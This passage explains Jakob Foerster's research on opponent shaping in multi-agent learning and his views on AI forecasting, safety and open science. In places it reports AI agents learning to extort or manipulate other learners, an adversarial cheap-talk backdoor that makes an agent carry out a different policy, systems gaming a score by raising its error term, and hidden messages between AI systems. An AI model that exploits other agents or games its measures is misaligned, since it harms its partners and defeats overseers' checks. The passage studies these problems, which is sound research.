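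On TalkRL, Foerster calls this result "an empirical finding so far" and says his group has no theoretical results to explain it. He believes the agents come close to a Nash equilibrium of the larger game. At such an equilibrium, neither agent could gain by modelling the other's model of itself in more depth, so there would be no endless regress. But the two agents trained together, on a schedule their designers chose. As the Hanabi experiments showed, success under those conditions may not carry over to a partner they did not train with.

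### Shaping as manipulation

An obvious objection is that shaping other agents manipulates them. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023), which Foerster co-wrote, even defines shaping as acting to "manipulate" another player's learning. Foerster also described a result on adversarial cheap talk, in which an adversary influenced another agent's learning though it could not affect the rewards or how the environment worked.

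Foerster replied on TalkRL that exploitation gives the exploited agents a reason to adopt shaping too. If an M-FOS agent enters a population of naive learners, it will exploit them. They would do better by switching to M-FOS, and once everyone has switched, they cooperate.

The scores support the first part of this argument. A naive learner that meets M-FOS scores −2.14 and would score −1.01 if it switched to M-FOS. However, the agent already using M-FOS scores −0.51 with a naive partner and only −1.01 with another M-FOS agent, so it benefits if others don't switch.

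Switching may also be expensive or impossible. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an article from Foerster's group, warns that using ever more capable learners to defend against extortion would take more computing power, which could widen existing inequalities. It also raises the possibility of a higher-level shaper that exploits M-FOS itself. People cannot install a new learning algorithm, but some will accept a loss to punish an extorter, which may make it relent. The trained agents mostly lacked this defence.

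The article describes a more direct remedy, which is to have M-FOS maximise the average reward of all players instead of its own. In the tests, this version steered every opponent to full cooperation. This suggests that whether shaping is useful or harmful depends on its goal. But somebody has to choose the shared goal, and Foerster's argument was meant to show that selfish agents would come to cooperate without one.

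LOLA is a milder case. Naive learners scored −1.52 against it and −1.98 against each other, so its shaping left them better off, though they still did worse than the LOLA agent.

### Tests with newer models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi tested whether language models can shape each other's learning. Two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, played each round by answering with a single word or letter. In the baseline, both copies were naive learners that updated their weights after every 20-round episode. In the main experiment, one copy was a shaper that updated only after each trial of five episodes, so it could learn how its earlier moves had changed its opponent. The shaper's prompt contained the latest moves and a running count of past outcomes.

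The payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma are on a different scale, with mutual defection worth 1 point to each player. Two naive learners each scored 1. The shaper scored 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, averaged over five training runs. The opponent would have earned at least 1 point by always defecting, but it had learned to keep cooperating with a player that almost always defected. The shaper did about as well against opponents that began by cooperating 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Giving a naive learner a summary of past play did not have the same effect, so the extra information alone does not explain the result.

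Shaping also helped both players when their interests were more closely aligned. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can hunt a hare alone for a smaller, safe reward. Naive learners settled on the hare in 90% of runs and averaged a reward of 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, and every run ended in cooperation.

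These experiments support two of Foerster's claims, that naive learners fall into mutual defection and that a shaper can exploit them. They do not test his reply to the charge of manipulation, because no shaper played another shaper. The model was also small even by 2025 standards, and the players could not talk to each other.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that reply. Its agents were small recurrent networks, not language models, and played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies chosen at random. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the moves and adapt during the game.

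The agents learned to cooperate under two different training methods, with ten runs of each. They fell back into mutual defection when the researchers either removed the fixed strategies or told each agent who its opponent was. Cooperation therefore depended on agents having to learn about their opponents during play.

Weis and colleagues then studied each step of the process separately. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good reply within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its tendency to adapt. Finally, they paired two extorters. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect. With the simpler of the two training methods, however, some pairs later returned to defection.

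This is good evidence for Foerster's idea that agents able to exploit weaker learners may cooperate with each other. It also corrects his claim on TalkRL that agents trained by standard independent reinforcement learning will "invariably" defect. The simpler method in this study used that kind of learning, with each agent treating the others as part of the environment. A varied set of opponents was enough to change the outcome, without any built-in model of how others learn.

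### The cyclist and the Waymo cars

Foerster's best-known example from outside the laboratory comes from cycling in San Francisco when he lived there. He knew that Waymo's self-driving cars were extremely passive, so he could be more aggressive around them. He says on TalkRL that if the cars had taken into account that he was learning from their behaviour, they would have honked and driven slightly more assertively. Instead, they let others bully them and ended up blocking roads.

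This is one cyclist's recollection, with no data on how other road users behaved, but it illustrates the difference between reacting to a person and shaping their future behavior. Braking for a cyclist who cuts in is the right move at that moment, but it also teaches the cyclist that cutting in works.

Waymo has since made its cars more assertive. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, said it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Katherine Bindley, who reported the story, described the early cars as "deferential" in WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). The change also caused problems. The Journal's examples, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025), include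 illegal U-turns and cars that slowed at stop signs without stopping.

Waymo made its cars more assertive, which is what Foerster recommended, but it gave a different reason. Ludwick told The Wall Street Journal that the company needed assertive cars to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. He did not say that people had learned to take advantage of them. Both explanations could be true, since a car that always yields will get stuck in heavy traffic whether or not anyone has learned to exploit it. The reporting therefore supports Foerster's complaint about passive cars, but not his explanation of the cause.

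From examples like this, Foerster concludes that every deployed machine learning system becomes a multi-agent learning problem. His case is strong when people adapt to a system, or when developers train new systems on data it helps to produce. Language models meet both conditions, because people change how they write and work in response to them, and their output ends up in later training data. But the claim doesn't hold for every system, since a program that sorts images of galaxies doesn't affect how the galaxies behave.

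## Opinions and forecasts: general AI, safety and open science

Foerster has also given opinions on broader questions, such as when general AI will arrive, how to make it safe, and whether companies or universities should lead its development. He has no experiments to support these opinions, but several are old enough to compare with what has happened since.

### General AI

In July 2020, Harris asked Foerster whether existing tools such as deep learning and reinforcement learning were enough to build a fully general AI. According to Harris, Foerster said no and thought general AI could be a century away, which made him one of the podcast's more pessimistic guests. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published GPT-3, an early sign of how far larger language models could go.

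His definition of learning may help explain the pessimism. He judged a learner by its sample complexity, meaning the number of examples it needs. By this standard evolution learns badly, because a species' genome improves only through millions of deaths, while a person can learn something from a handful of examples. AI methods in 2020 also needed enormous amounts of data.

By 2023 he had changed his mind, conceding that training large models on human text had proved a faster route to roughly intelligent systems than his own, which was to let agents invent language by interacting. "Ilya was right and I was wrong", he told TalkRL, evidently meaning Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Years earlier, Sutskever had asked him whether he had tried a bigger LSTM (a type of neural network), and Foerster had replied that he was already calculating exact gradients, as if he had unlimited data. That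 reply was reasonable for the small games he was studying, where naive learners defect even with exact gradients.

He now thought that current systems could reach about human level on many tasks, but he distinguished this from radically surpassing people. He argued that human abilities came from biological and cultural evolution among many interacting people, and that text records the results, which a model can learn by imitation. To go far beyond them, a model might have to produce its own data, train in simulation and perhaps interact with other learning agents. His working assumption was that "data is finite, but compute will be near infinite".

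He was interested in unsupervised environment design, an approach in which a "teacher" program creates practice environments for a "student" agent, typically ones where the student does much worse than it could. As the student improves, the teacher has to find new weaknesses, so the training material doesn't run out the way a fixed collection of text does.

The prediction about self-generated data has done well. In reinforcement learning on language models, the model writes an answer y to a problem x, and a checker gives it a reward R, for instance by running a program's tests. Training then adjusts the weights θ to maximise

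J(θ) = E_{y ∼ π_θ(· | x)} [ R(x, y) ]

The model generates the answers itself, so it can find solutions that no human wrote down. It still starts from human text, as Foerster expected in 2023 when he proposed building on language models instead of starting from scratch.

His view in January 2025 has held up less well. He told Cashin-Garbutt that language models were "not very good at decision-making or taking actions", and that reinforcement learning would matter once the existing approaches to language models had run their course. Companies were already combining the two. OpenAI had announced o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, within a week of the interview.

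By late 2026, agents built on language models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Muse Spark Open fixed bugs and added features in an iPhone app, and edited video by operating professional software, while running on desktop computers. Foerster was right that reinforcement learning would help language models act, but wrong about the order of events. His criticism still partly applies to decisions that depend on an unfamiliar partner, where Hayler and colleagues found frequent failures in 2026.

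The prediction about many interacting agents is harder to judge. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (about a century of continuous work for one agent), according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

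A large team can succeed without its members helping each other. If each of n agents works alone and has a chance p of finding the answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10,000 agents each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. To attribute a success to interaction between the agents, one would have to compare the team with the same number of agents working separately. One would also have to give an older model a team of the same size to show that the number of agents, rather than the strength of the model, was responsible.

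OpenAI also controlled every agent, so the case falls in the easy cooperative setting. Foerster suggested in 2023 that agents might become more capable by training among other agents, which is different from deploying a team of already trained agents. The proof is strong evidence that current systems can go beyond what human mathematicians had achieved, but weak evidence for his explanation of how they would do so.

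The century Foerster allowed for general AI in 2020 now looks far too long, whether or not today's systems count as fully general. Deep learning and reinforcement learning, which he thought insufficient, are still the main tools.

### Narrow systems and Goodhart's law

For safety, Foerster prefers AI systems that can do only their job. On TalkRL he joked that he did not want his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to be able to build a dirty bomb. He wanted it to clean the floor reliably, perhaps with a certificate to prove it, and to be able to do almost nothing else. Even if a language model could do the cleaning, he would rather use language models during training, to generate data and practice environments, and then deploy a smaller policy on the device.

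A narrow system can do less damage than a general one if someone misuses it, and engineers can test it against a short list of requirements, but it isn't automatically secure. Foerster's work on adversarial cheap talk concerns agents that learn a single task. An adversary that could only add irrelevant bits to what such an agent observed still learned to plant a backdoor during training, and could later make the agent carry out a completely different policy. The group proved that, with enough data, the attack fails against an agent that stores a separate entry for every situation, but this defence is of little use to a robot, which meets too many situations to list.

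In February 2025, Foerster discussed goal misalignment on Machine Learning Street Talk. Metacast connects this part of the conversation with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The show notes list the subjects without his arguments, but the basic problem is easy to set out. Suppose a developer wants a system with high true value V and can only observe a score M = V + E, where E is error. If V and E are independent and normally distributed around zero, then a system with score M has an expected true value of

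E[V | M] = M · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

where σ_V² and σ_E² are their variances. When the variances are equal, a system that scores 10 points above average is only 5 points better on average. Choosing the top scorer partly selects for luck. Training can make this worse, because a system that learns to raise E directly gets a higher score with no gain in value.

In Foerster's Hanabi research, Other-Play agents scored highly in cross-play but not in games with an imitation of a human player.

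The same episode compared "swarm intelligence" with a single general AI and discussed democratic control of AI development. Having many systems avoids dependence on one developer and one set of goals. However, Foerster's own experiments suggest a drawback, because learning agents can fall into mutual defection and separately trained teams can fail to understand each other. He also worries about hidden messages between AI systems. Decentralisation would replace the problem of controlling one powerful system with the problem of getting many to cooperate, which may be easier but is far from solved.

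### Open source as a safety strategy

When Cashin-Garbutt asked how he kept his lab's methods safe, Foerster first said that they could solve only the tasks they were trained on and did not raise the concerns that come with powerful generative AI. He added that somebody could still use them for harm, so the lab would release everything to let security researchers see the methods and prepare defences. He called this "the only hope I have for AI safety in the long term", because it would draw on the collective intelligence of many scientists.

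This argument is fairly modest when applied to his lab's algorithms, because a learning algorithm for small simulated tasks gives an attacker much less than a finished general model does. It needs more support when it extends to general models, and Foerster had helped to supply some the year before. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), which he wrote with Eiras, Petrov and others, argues that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks. Outside researchers can examine and improve open models, and people without a large budget can adapt them to their own needs. For the longer term, the paper argues that openness would help researchers work on alignment and keep power from concentrating in a few hands. It also warns that regulation, which some leading AI companies were calling for, could damage open development.

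The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, says that open models help research but also sets out the main objections to releasing model weights. Developers cannot recall the weights after release, and users can more easily remove safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in an open model, it can only stop offering new downloads, whereas it could quickly restrict access to a closed one.

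Foerster's other reason for openness is political. He told Cashin-Garbutt that he was "not a big fan of the accumulation of power in closed-source AI companies". The technologist Ramez Naam goes further in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He calls concentrated power the greatest risk and argues for spreading AI capabilities widely, while acknowledging that many safety thinkers prefer a few models under tight control.

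Heads of government may be a greater danger than companies, though. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys its controllers. Most of this risk involves a head of government. Company leaders account for only about 8 percentage points, since governments can usually stop a company. These are mostly one writer's gut estimates. If they are roughly right, open source would still weaken a company's control over the technology, but it could also help an autocracy catch up.

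### The cryptography findings

A decision in December 2026 tested both sides of this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

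The case for withholding is strong here because a software patch can't fix the mathematics. Users have to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods now would help attackers while most defenders still had months of work left. Releasing the models could do the same, since anyone might then get them to repeat the discovery.

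But secrecy has drawbacks that follow from Foerster's argument. Outside cryptographers can't check the findings or use the methods to look for related weaknesses. Two closed companies and the government they told now hold very valuable knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI note that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, which is a reason for wide scrutiny. To defend the research, they also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That view also implies that withholding the methods only delays adversaries.

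Delaying publication is worthwhile if defenders finish the switch before an attacker finds the weaknesses. Two companies made their discoveries separately within months, so others may soon do the same. Foerster spoke of the long term, so his view is compatible with a delay. But his idea that defenders benefit from seeing everything fails when they need much longer to respond than attackers need to strike. The companies have not said when, or whether, they will publish.

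### Meta's partial retreat from openness

When Foerster returned to Meta part-time in 2024, he wanted his team to "leapfrog" the closed generative AI efforts with new approaches. He told Cashin-Garbutt that Meta's research lab was one of the few places pursuing ambitious goals with large resources, and that he wanted to strengthen open science there.

Meta now develops both open and closed models. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under a permissive licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). In October it released the weights of the much larger Muse Spark Open. Meta says that such releases help safety work across the field. It also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because open weights raise concerns of their own.

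Days earlier, however, Meta had introduced its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept them closed. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks these close to the best models from other American companies, but places Muse Spark Open behind the leading open Chinese models. Muse Spark Open's licence requires products to display "Built with Muse", limits acceptable uses, and makes companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue seek a separate agreement.

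### Universities and BOLD

Foerster was already hopeful about academia before he returned to Meta. On TalkRL in 2023 he said that groundbreaking, long-term innovation comes out of universities almost by definition, "has always come, and I want to say will always come". He argued that companies are good at spending large sums on fairly safe projects, but can't keep funding open-ended exploration because it doesn't fit their incentives. He counted papers in famous journals among the safe returns. Universities kept deep learning going through decades of unpopularity before companies took it up.

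The history of deep learning supports his claim, but "always" is too strong. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. Foerster's own career includes more exceptions. He worked on LOLA and ran his first Hanabi experiments during internships at OpenAI and DeepMind, respectively, and developed zero-shot coordination at Facebook. His prediction will also be hard to test soon, because he says that academic breakthroughs take much longer to appear than company results.

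Universities can at least compete better in his field now. He told Cashin-Garbutt that running both the simulation and the learning agent on graphics chips lets an academic lab do experiments about 1,000 times faster. Researchers can now use a few chips to answer questions that once needed a data centre. The speedup applies mainly to simulated tasks and does not make it cheap to train a large language model.

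With BOLD, announced in June 2026, Foerster is trying to give academic research more scale by merging five research groups. In his statement to UKRI, the public body funding it, he said Britain could not win the AI race simply by outspending the largest technology companies. He proposed "discovering fundamentally new ways to build AI" that would be more efficient, more open and better aligned with human needs. At the launch in September, he told the University of Oxford that BOLD would let researchers "attempt what would otherwise seem impossible".

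BOLD's research plan continues several of his earlier concerns. According to the University of Oxford, one part is to find alternatives to backpropagation (the standard way of working out how to adjust a neural network's weights) that use less computing power, memory and energy. Another is to train AI to work with people, including as a partner in scientific research. The third concerns robots that learn from limited data using onboard computers. BOLD also plans to release its model weights, training software and evaluation data, and to study how individuals and organisations can develop AI without relying on a central company.

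Jim Naismith, who heads Oxford's mathematical, physical and life sciences division, said that BOLD would seek breakthroughs outside the current approach to language models. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, stressed cheaper AI, economic growth and less reliance on others. Foerster has not rejected language models in his own statements, and in 2023 he proposed building on them.

Most of BOLD's government funding depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. Ntumba, in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, describes a lab with £30 million of government funding. UKRI has offered up to £60 million for BOLD and a second lab together, but initially only about £8 million each. The full £30 million would be £5 million a year over six years.

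Computing power is a bigger advantage. BOLD has 3 million hours of graphics chip time on the British supercomputer Isambard, according to *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), a recruitment notice on the website of ELLIS, a European AI research network. That equals about 340 chips running for a year. The lab hopes to expand its computing power to the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used to train AI.

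BOLD also offers up to 12 fellows full academic freedom and salaries of up to £84,663, and invites applications from researchers at leading AI companies. The fellowships last 12 months and may be extended. Foerster argues for universities on the grounds that they can explore for years without a guaranteed return. A one-year post gives a researcher little time to do that.
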